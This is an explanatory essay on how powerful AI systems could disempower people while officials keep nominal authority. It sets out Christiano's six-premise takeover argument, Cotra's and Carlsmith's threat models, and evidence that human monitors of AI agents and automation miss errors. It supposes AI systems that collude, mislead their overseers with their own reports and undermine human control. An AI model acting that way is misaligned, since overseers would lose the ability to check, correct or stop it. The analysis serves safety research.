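# Whether a powerful AI could overthrow human institutions while people remain nominally in control

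## The claim and the world it assumes

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain power over society that people did not mean to give them and cannot take back. In one of several routes researchers have imagined, companies, governments and armies hand more and more of their work to AI systems because the systems do it well. Directors, ministers and generals keep their titles and legal powers, but then the systems stop serving them and nobody can force the systems to obey. Paul Christiano's talk to fellow researchers, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), gives a compact account of this route. Christiano had earlier led a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that worked on getting language models to do what people want.

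### A world that AI systems run

In the world Christiano describes, AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, and design and operate robots. They write the large majority of all code, handle complicated lawsuits, make most trades and run most investment firms. They would also fight a war if one broke out. People still act in these fields but depend on AI systems to tell them what is going on and advise them on strategy. All of this happens before anything goes wrong. Christiano gave no date for this world, saying only that an industry whose economic impact doubles every year does not take long to grow from billions of dollars to trillions (about ten doublings).

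The military part of the claim is important and easy to overlook. In an earlier interview with Daniel Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano said that unless people were really careful, AI systems would end up running most of the militaries that mattered. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar forecast from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expects AI to be in military and other critical systems within a few years, because a country that held back would risk complete dominance by its adversaries. These are forecasts, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

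Such a world would be hard for people to follow. There would be a great many AI systems, and each would think faster than any person and have far more expertise in its own field. Today someone who puts an AI system to work often has to understand the job quite well first, but Christiano expects AI to take over that step too. He conceded to an audience member that people would understand more if there were fewer systems and more human labour behind each one. He also thinks such ignorance is normal and not bad in itself. Most people have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works but trust that somebody does, while in the world he assumes there may be no person who does.

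If people cannot judge how an AI system reaches its decisions, they let it act, look at the outcome, and train it to produce more of the outcomes they like. Decisions also come too quickly for people to keep up, so AI systems detect and correct most of the bad behaviour of other AI systems and do much of ordinary law enforcement.

Christiano concludes that if all of these systems wanted to disempower people for some reason, it is "quite likely that they would succeed". He does not regard this as the controversial part of his argument, because it is also true in the futures he hopes for. Hopeful stories about AI usually rely on good systems to keep bad ones in check, which already requires people to trust the good ones. In the good futures, though, people wait to enter this position until they are confident that the systems would not try to take over, either because the evidence has shown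 the worry to be mistaken or because researchers have dealt with it. He therefore sees the dispute as being over whether the systems would ever try. A critic may still object to an earlier part of the argument, either the amount of delegation he assumes or the inference that systems that run things would win a fight.

One listener objected that the claim is already true of the power grid, because a large fraction of humanity would die if it failed. Christiano largely agreed, and said the same might be true of cars. But his claim is about the most sophisticated AI systems, and he thinks it becomes true of them only with time. He thought people would probably have been fine if every system built with deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data, the method behind today's AI) had turned on them at once in 2023. He had also argued in an earlier essay, *What failure looks like*,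 that people can clear up and rebuild after an ordinary accident, whereas after this kind of failure they would share the world with capable systems that seek influence and that they probably could not get rid of.

### The older picture

For a long time, writing on the subject centred on a single machine. In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called its position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In these accounts, one AI system becomes far more capable than anyone expected and outwits the people who still run the rest of the world. *What failure looks like* calls this the "stereotyped image" of an AI catastrophe and treats it as probably wrong. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* that Christiano's story was much more gradual than the usual one, Christiano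 agreed that this was true of the middle of his range of bad outcomes. In that part of the range, people lose their grip on events over a fair amount of time, though the final failure could still be abrupt.

He still thinks the older picture fits dangers that might come particularly soon, before AI is in wide use. It also fits a world in which AI improves very fast, since factories, courts and armies would then have little time to adopt it. *What failure looks like* says that faster progress makes the broad deployment its story assumes less likely. In that case similar problems would arise inside one laboratory instead of across the economy. So the six premises below are an argument about one kind of future, and someone who expects a sudden leap in AI's ability has other reasons to worry.

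Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, has shown how the two pictures connect. He treats the single dominant machine as the extreme case of what he calls "global vulnerability conditions", in which people stay in power only because their efforts to restrict AI systems succeed, because the systems choose not to seek power, or both. Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid the extreme case, mainly because other powerful AI systems would be around to help contain any one of them, for example by tightening computer security or checking its work. But people who guard against the older danger this way face the newer one, because the AI systems they rely on to restrain each other could team up, or each could stop working for them. Carlsmith lists other protections, including simpler AI programs that make no long-term plans, tools that do not use AI, and people themselves with the infrastructure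 they already hold. He still expects the default path to lead to some kind of vulnerability.

### The terms of the argument

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, such as running code or sending orders. In remarks published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that a person reads each answer a chatbot gives, whereas an agent may work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, and that more autonomy means less oversight. Carlsmith uses the word more narrowly, for systems that search through possible plans, choose among them by some set of criteria, and carry out the choice. These systems also understand the world well enough to see where power would be useful, and aim for results far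 enough in the future that power would help achieve them. He calls this the dangerous type, and thinks that AI systems without some of these traits could do a great deal of useful work. When researchers say an AI system "wants" something, they usually mean that it has criteria of this sort, and the word need not imply feelings.

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and has formal authority over it. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, even if a person still signs it off. If a bank manager approves every loan an AI system recommends and lacks the time or knowledge to question any of them, the manager has delegated the lending decisions.

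A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its operators did not intend and would reject. Christiano's test, in the conversation with Filan, is whether the system is trying to do what its users want. A system that tries but makes mistakes is unreliable rather than misaligned. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system can behave catastrophically without consciousness or hostility, for instance because its designers specified the goal badly. Filan asked why such a system should be so much worse than a bad employee. Christiano liked the comparison, but said that if machines do nearly all the important thinking, it is as if every living person had ten bad employees, some of them in the army.

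Christiano uses "takeover" to mean the total disempowerment of humanity. In *Without specific countermeasures*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems", which leaves room for a takeover without fighting. Official documents tend to use the broader term "loss of control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording refers to a single model, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers one or more systems. It also says that people may passively cede control or AI systems may actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals.

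### Six premises

Christiano's talk covers why AI systems will be able to take over, why they might be motivated to, and why many of them might do it together. The full argument needs six premises.

1. Companies, governments and armed forces delegate vital functions to AI systems, including the monitoring of other AI systems.
2. People's control over those functions becomes nominal: they keep formal authority, with no assurance that the systems will carry out orders or that anyone will notice failures.
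3. The systems, acting together, could defeat the people who tried to stop them.
4. The systems would gain by trying, judged by the aims they in fact pursue.
5. Enough of them would act at once.
6. People could not undo the result.

The conclusion depends on all six, and evidence for one does not support the others. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every argument of this kind needs separate evidence for each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe.

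Someone who doubts the first premise, perhaps because they think armed forces change too slowly, can still accept every claim about the systems' motives. The systems may be misaligned and ready to rebel but lack the means. The second premise does not follow from the first because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, people who delegate may keep real powers of decision, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A firm that hands its payroll to a contractor, for example, can still dismiss the contractor. The third premise can be false even if the first two are true, since people may have lost track of what happens in the warehouses and on the trading floors but still command enough force to win.

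In Christiano's good futures, the first three premises are true and the fourth is false. He was also least sure about the fourth. He called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put the chance of the failures he described at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. Carlsmith likewise finds the case for the fourth premise much less clear than the case that AI systems will be capable of such plans. Showing that power would be useful to a system isn't enough to establish the premise, because the system might fail to gain power, might be averse to what gaining it would require, or might do well enough by carrying on as it is.

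Someone can accept all of that and reject the fifth premise, because many systems may be misaligned in different ways and report or resist one another. How much they would differ depends partly on who makes them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites figures from 2025 in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through their own software. The sixth premise is also separate, since people could still recover from a revolt that succeeded for a month.

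The six premises are logically separate, but their probabilities are linked. If someone gave each an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be about 26 per cent. That figure is too low to the extent that heavy dependence on AI makes several of the premises likelier at once. Such dependence gives the systems more means to win, which makes trying less risky for them, and it makes the result harder to reverse. The links can also strengthen a sceptic's case, because a good reason to doubt that the systems could win is also a reason to doubt that they would try.

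If we reject the fourth and fifth premises, the scenario no longer includes a revolt, but the first, second and sixth premises remain. People could then lose their say over institutions that no longer need them, even if no AI system turns on its operator.

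## Control in name and control in fact

In the interview with Filan, Christiano compared people in a failing AI future to a very rich person who, on paper, can have almost anything done. This person gives instructions to subordinates, but "somehow nothing really ends up ever happening". They still have their money and legal rights, but they don't know whom to talk to, can't find out what is going on, and never learn whom to hold accountable.

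Christiano called this his default picture of failure because he didn't expect people to push back very hard. If they did, he thought, the slow drift would become more like violent conflict. The comparison therefore describes a period before any open revolt, when the second premise is already true but few people have noticed. The rich person's control is only nominal. Effective control is the ability to find out what a system does, to change it or stop it, and to bear the consequences of doing so.

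### A test of effective control

While an AI system works well, its operator cannot easily tell the two kinds of control apart, because in both cases the system does what the operator asks. A useful test has to concern what the operator could do if the system stopped cooperating. The test below is this report's own. It has three questions:

- **Information.** Can the operator learn what is happening from sources that the system does not supply?
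- **Execution.** Can people carry out the operator's order without the system's cooperation?
- **Alternative.** If the operator stops using the system, is there another way to do the job, or to do without it, at a cost the operator could bear?

Operators have effective control of an AI system only if they are able to stop it, know when to stop it, and are willing to do so. Operators who learn about the system's work only from the system itself will not know when to stop it. Even those who know when to stop it and are able to may still be unwilling if stopping it would do more damage than leaving it on.

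The test is stricter than one common view of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to a person's reasons. It meets the tracing condition if someone can trace its behaviour back to a responsible person who understood it and could influence it. A perfectly obedient AI system would meet the tracking condition even if its operator could not stop it. That may be enough for everyday purposes, but it offers no protection if the system stops obeying.

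### Four cases

Someone who orders a kettle from one of the Amazon warehouses that Christiano mentioned does not know how the warehouse works. The customer can still tell whether the kettle arrived without asking the warehouse, and if it didn't, can ask a bank to reverse the payment and buy a kettle elsewhere. The customer can do all this without understanding the warehouse, so effective control cannot be the same thing as understanding. The customer controls only the purchase, but that was all the customer set out to control. If the bank and every rival shop ran on the same AI system as the warehouse, the customer could lose these abilities while understanding just as much as before.

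A pilot supervising an autopilot has instruments, a window and a way to disconnect the automation. The pilot's authority over the aircraft depends partly on the manufacturer. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) contrast Airbus, which builds in limits that the pilot cannot exceed, with Boeing, which gives warnings that the pilot can override. With either aircraft, a pilot who disconnects the autopilot has to fly by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that shutting a process down is a good response to a fault when shutdown is simple and inexpensive, but that somebody has to stabilise an aircraft in the air. A pilot who can no longer fly well by hand may therefore lack effective control even if the disconnect button works.

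Suppose a minister signs regulations drafted by an AI system. The signature has legal force, and the minister may withhold it. But if the same system also writes the briefings that predict each regulation's effects and the reports on its results, the minister has no other source of information. If the system also pays the benefits and issues the licences, refusing to sign blocks new rules, but the system continues to administer the old ones. Another minister might use the same drafting system but employ officials who gather their own figures, inspectors who visit the places concerned, and lawyers who could write a clumsier version in a month. Both ministers have the same legal powers, but only the second has effective control.

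For an AI-run power grid with a working manual switch, the answer on execution is clearly yes, because the switch physically cuts off the AI system. The answer on information is less certain, because people would notice a blackout for themselves but might miss a slow decline in maintenance. The hardest question is what happens after someone throws the switch. If engineers can run the grid by hand, even badly, the switch gives them effective control. If they can't, throwing it would cause the deadly blackout that Christiano's listener had in mind, so people couldn't realistically use it.

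### Controlling AI, or controlling what matters

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* starts from what people want rather than from the machine. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided they would not come about anyway. People do not control the sunrise, for example, because it would happen without them. Control has four requirements. Whoever has it must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls "requisite variety". Finally, the goals of the different parts of their organisation or machinery must fit together well enough.

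Command over things is not enough for control. In the paper's example, a farmer has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. The paper argues that people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, without directly controlling AI systems. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

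This is a good objection to treating every loss of command over AI as a disaster. If the food keeps arriving, people who cannot command the systems that grow and ship it may have lost nothing they value. But the food must arrive reliably, and where AI systems do all the growing and shipping, the supply is only as reliable as their continued good behaviour, which the later premises put in doubt. People would not depend on that behaviour if they had farms, stores and lorries that could feed them in an emergency without AI. They would then be in control by both the paper's definition and the three-part test. A society that has no such fallback, but whose systems have always worked well, is arguably in control by the definition but only nominally in control by the test.

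The paper adds that whether people have control depends on which people are meant and at what level. A company may keep effective control of its AI systems while the town it supplies has none, and a person can lose control of small things but keep control of large ones. So the claim that "people remain in control" is too vague to test unless it specifies which people and what they control.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes power *over* from power *to*. One party has power *over* another to the extent that it can get the other to do things it would not otherwise do. Power *to* is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and Bales focuses on the capacity to build a flourishing life. Having power over people need not disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but does so with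 their consent and for their benefit. One party can also gain power to do things without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while leaving millions of people healthier and able to do more.

Given this distinction, showing that AI systems will gain power is not enough to show that people will lose it. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern the power to do things, since money and technology help with almost any goal. Only illegitimate power over others necessarily takes something away from them. An argument that AI systems will disempower people therefore has to show either that they would acquire that kind of power, or that the way they get or use resources would leave people worse off.

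Bales distinguishes three possible harms. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to make good daily lives, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One can occur without another. Bales imagines people running a flourishing society with most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Those people would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Christiano's rich person might likewise live in comfort but have no say in anything.

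Domination can be active or merely potential. On a view that Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, being able to control someone illegitimately counts as dominating them, even if one never does it. Bales thinks there is a strong case that people would be dominated in this sense if numerous, highly capable AI systems ran crucial military and economic systems and used that position to gain wealth, technology and political power. He then turns to the active form, where he thinks more work is needed. The potential form is closer to the second premise, though, because people with only nominal control depend on the systems continuing to behave well. Anyone who objects to dependence itself will find this bad even if nothing ever goes wrong, but people who care only about results can reply that trustworthy systems are enough. Christiano's good futures depend on that reply.

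Bales regards the arguments for the more radical outcomes as speculative, partly because they depend on AI systems having goals of enormous scope. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. The second premise requires much less, because an operator who forgets how to work without a system can lose effective control of it even if the system has no ambitions.

### The job of watching a machine

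Institutions that hand work to AI usually plan to keep a person in charge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human oversight the safeguard every legal regime relies on, and asks what conditions the overseer must meet for that oversight to be real. Psychologists had studied this question for decades before anyone asked it about today's AI.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers of industrial plants and flight decks automate whatever they can and leave the human operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Automation makes both jobs harder. Manual skills fade without use, and people learn how to respond to unusual situations only by practising and seeing the results. After years of monitoring a machine, a once experienced operator may be a beginner again, but has to take over when something has gone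 wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Taking over manual control also requires a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would get this by coming into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm does not have that time.

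Watching is no easier, because experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Managers can make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's most serious point was that a firm installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow the decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable overall.

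Some of her remedies correspond closely to the three-part test. She proposed wiring the displays of the most important measurements directly to the plant, so that operators would not depend on the computer for them. She also suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on simulators. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wrote, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. The lost efficiency gives competing firms and armies an obvious reason not to adopt this last remedy.

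The computers of 1983 followed fixed rules, but later accidents fit her account. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot shut itself off. Amid many alerts, the crew stalled the aircraft and never understood that they had done so. The crash killed 228 people, according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*. In the CSET brief, Kahn and colleagues report that automation has made flying safer overall, but that some investigators and commentators feared so much protection from error had weakened pilots' skills. An airline can reasonably accept worse handling of rare emergencies in return for far fewer of them. That trade-off seems harder to justify for a possible takeover, a rare emergency that people may get only one chance to handle.

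Authority to override a system is also of little use to people who do not know enough about it. Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could push the plane's nose down to prevent a stall. Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not explained it well, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

### When soldiers and managers defer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. The CSET brief illustrates this with a military example, comparing two American air-defence systems with nearly the same capabilities, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. The Army preferred to run Patriot in its automatic mode and trained crews largely by rote. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The brief quotes a researcher who described the crews as "nominally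 in control" while they ceded responsibility to the machine. It says that a person had confirmed the mistaken target in some of the incidents.

Breaking Defense gives a different account of the second aircraft, which illustrates the question about execution. After the first shootdown, the Army had put the launchers on standby so that they could not fire by themselves. A sensor glitch then produced a false report of an incoming missile, and an officer ordered crews to bring the launchers to "ready", meaning prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to a computer that was still in automatic mode, which fired at once and killed a US Navy pilot. The crews had obeyed the order and the machinery had worked, but the officer had not chosen to fire. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, told Breaking Defense that a complacent or inattentive person in such a post provides only "the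 illusion of human judgment".

The Navy had taken the opposite approach with AEGIS, assigning several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft and teaching them to doubt the equipment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, already fighting Iranian ships, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who had effective control, reported a military one that was descending. Anyone arguing for human control should acknowledge that it protects against one kind of failure but leaves room for others.

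The brief's example from civilian life does not involve AI. Faulty accounting software at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, for embezzlement. There was plenty of evidence against the software, but those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves. Effective control therefore requires information from outside the system, and somebody with authority has to believe it.

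### Experiments on people who check AI

Case studies are a biased sample because they usually leave out the days when the supervisor did well. Experiments give a better idea of how often people miss errors. One trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9 per cent for the others.

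Training did not make the doctors immune to misleading advice, even though they were free to ignore it. But the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. It does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

An earlier experiment with mammograms produced much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 images with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The AI product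 was fictional and erred far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures are a poor guide to daily practice.

Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. Where experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of an AI system's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the system usually caught such errors, and together they made fewer errors overall. But the paper also notes that the system would correct itself when a doctor asked about a fabrication,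 so the trial is much less reassuring about a misaligned system than about an honest one that makes mistakes.

Soldiers may do better than the Patriot crews did. Lauren Kahn, the first author of the CSET brief, later co-wrote *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when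 told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way.

The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but says it cannot prove this. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the public were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. People who can do a job themselves have less reason to defer, which is Bainbridge's point. The figures for following wrong advice also come only from rounds in which participants could see enough to check the answer, whereas supervisors in the world Christiano describes often cannot check it.

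Many software developers now supervise AI agents. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can write and run programs and may ask the user's permission before executing a command. According to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of poor supervision. In an Anthropic test reported in an online article by Hyrax, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline over a session.

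Anthropic sells the product and gains when its agent can work without interruption, so the comparison calls for some caution. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect from the older research on attention. It also fits a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which participants corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. Anthropic responded by letting the classifier do the checking by default on most of its plans. This is probably safer today, and it is also an example of the first premise, since people are bad at monitoring AI and so hand the task to AI.

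In the same data, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. If that is right, people could keep a real say over what an agent sets out to do even after they stop checking how it does it. They would still need an independent way to find out whether the agent kept to the plan.

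None of these experiments involved a system that was trying to get something past its supervisor. The errors were either honest mistakes or planted by researchers, and they were not timed for when the supervisor was tired or aimed at what the supervisor could not check. The results therefore probably understate the risk from misaligned systems. But the experiments mostly tested people working alone, whereas a hospital or an army can add second opinions, audits and inspections. The experiments are good evidence that one person's approval is a weak safeguard. They are much weaker evidence about whether a whole institution would lose effective control, and almost no evidence about whether it could carry out an order without the system or would be willing to switch it off.

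### Depending on what nobody understands

The person who bought the kettle can control it without understanding it, and everyone already depends on banks, medicines and power stations they cannot explain. A sceptic may therefore ask what is new about AI. Christiano accepts that people rely on things they don't understand. Even a data centre looks to him rather like a living thing, which somehow recovers from damage in ways he does not fully grasp. He replies that today at least somebody understands each part.

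The reply is not very strong as a claim about knowledge. Farmers grew crops for thousands of years before anyone understood plant biology, and doctors still prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. People were protected in these cases because they could see the results for themselves and try something else. Unlike a crop, an AI system that runs a service may supply the reports on its own performance, and if it is misaligned, it may have a reason to make them misleading.

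The reply works better as a claim about people. An engineer who understands part of the power grid can tell the government what is happening there without relying on the control software. The engineer can also operate the equipment by hand and train others to do so. Such people can be wrong or disloyal, but there are many of them, they live in the society that depends on the grid, and the government can have them check one another. A society that employs enough of them can answer yes to all three questions about a system even if most of its citizens and all of its ministers don't understand it.

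The sceptic is therefore right about a good deal. Nothing about AI itself forces an institution to dismiss the people who could question or replace it, and an institution that keeps those people in practice can delegate a lot of work without its control becoming merely nominal. But these people are expensive, and they seem to do nothing while the systems work well. Bainbridge remarked that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The second premise is likely to become true wherever institutions decline to pay for that training.

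## How much is being handed to AI, and whether armed forces will follow

Institutions need to pay for such training only where they have handed real work to AI. By late 2026, some have handed over a great deal and others very little. Armed forces matter most, because it would be much harder for AI systems to defeat anyone if they controlled payrolls and warehouses but no weapons.

AI systems differ in how much they are allowed to do without human approval. Some only advise, as when an analyst reads an AI's summary and decides what to do. Others act once a person approves, as when an engineer accepts a change that an AI agent has written to a program. Others act without anyone approving each action. Approval can become a formality without any change in the rules, as when a bank manager signs every loan without checking it, so official descriptions tend to understate how much an institution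 has delegated.

### Writing software

Delegation has probably gone furthest in software. Users of Claude Code once had to approve many of its commands, but on most of Anthropic's plans a classifier now checks them by default, so much of the work is done without a person's approval.

Developers can still inspect, reject or redo a finished program, and they can usually reverse a mistake with little effort if they find it before anyone relies on the program. That makes software an easy place to start delegating work to AI, but a poor guide to how quickly people would delegate work in which mistakes are permanent.

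### Offices, markets and power grids

The US Defense Department is starting a pilot programme that will use AI to manage the classification of sensitive military information, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. Officials there say outdated procedures are putting the department's mission at risk. Classification determines who in government may read what. The pilot is far from handing that work over entirely, but an AI system that did it alone would influence which facts reach the officials who are supposed to check AI systems.

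The department has also set procedures for developing software with AI assistance, which took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Armed forces keep ships and aircraft for decades but change the software in them much more often, so AI-written code can reach old equipment long before anyone replaces the equipment.

Machines in finance and electricity acted without human approval long before today's AI. Trading firms have let programs place orders by themselves for decades, and in 2012 faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour. On a power grid, protective relays disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second, before any engineer could look at it. These examples show that people will let a machine act alone when a decision has to come faster than a person can make it.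 Most of this older automation, however, follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and tested. It can fail badly, but it does not form plans, so it is not the kind of delegation the takeover argument depends on.

An exchange can suspend trading for an hour and reopen, but a power grid has to match supply to demand continuously. An AI agent that took over balancing the grid would therefore be much harder to pause than one that traded shares.

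### What armed forces already delegate

The clearest military case so far is targeting. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, helps US forces find and process targets. It has mainly used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, and has recently added large language models. Jake Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, reports an official's figures in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to the official, staff used to process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised the number to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

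US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. A staff that can process 5,000 a day has far more targets than the campaign hit on an average day. Formally, people make the decisions, with advice from Maven. But if 50 officers shared 5,000 targets over a ten-hour shift, each would have six minutes per target. With ten officers, it would be just over a minute. How many people share the work, and what they can check in the time, matters more than whether somebody signs off.

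Drones are less autonomous than they are reputed to be. Ukraine launches roughly 9,000 a day, and human pilots steer most of them through an onboard camera. Some carry an AI guidance module, which one Ukrainian firm sells for $300. If the radio link fails, the module can keep the drone heading for a target the pilot has already chosen, but the pilot can no longer change their mind. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Each of these systems still needs at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025.

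Full autonomy is easiest to find in defensive weapons. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 could fire without a new human decision. They were built that way because an incoming missile leaves very little time to respond, which is still true. Steckler, who wants people to keep authority over the use of force, accepts that total autonomy can save lives when a missile is heading for a city.

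AI is also moving into command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes applications from defence contractors that assign tasks to drones automatically and propose plans of attack to soldiers. The contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, so Fujimoto and Benz think general-purpose models will probably be built into these tools. The Pentagon's strategy for connecting command across the services relies on AI to sort and analyse incoming information with increasing autonomy, and one of its stated aims is to include nuclear command and communications. That need not give AI any say over a launch, but a commander who decides alone, using a picture that AI systems put together, is in much the same position as the minister whose briefings and results both come from one system.

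### Cotra's argument that defence against AI requires AI

Ajeya Cotra gives the main reason to expect people to hand much more over to AI in *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. People will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI systems can already find so many weaknesses in important software that developers have to use AI to find and repair them in time. Cotra expects the same to happen with financial fraud, which could become too fast and subtle for human auditors, and with propaganda, which people might need AI to filter. If small drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, governments might need drone police to prevent murder.

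Cotra then extends the pattern to war. Each country's armed forces would need AI to defend against other countries' AI-run forces, and eventually all of them would be "wholly dependent" on it. This could happen even if no general liked the result, as long as each government believed that its rivals would go ahead and that its own forces would lose without the same help. She calls the situation "extremely precarious", because AI companies are likely to train all these systems in broadly similar ways, and that training could give the systems reasons to undermine human control.

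People could also come to depend on a single supplier. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead might end up with systems that no rival system could check. People might then have to rely on that company's AI to protect them from that same AI. Cotra worries about this even if the AI obeys perfectly, since it might obey the company's chief executive instead of the government. She suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law, with an outside party verifying both.

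The comparison with police cars supports only part of this. Officers who get cars still drive them, and can still get out and walk. Defenders become dependent in Cotra's sense only if they need AI systems that act by themselves and lose every other way of defending themselves. Software repair meets the condition about speed fairly well, although engineers can often test a repair before installing it. Intercepting missiles and drones meets it better. Guarding a base, repairing a bridge and occupying a town meet it badly, because they take hours or years and a person can keep up.

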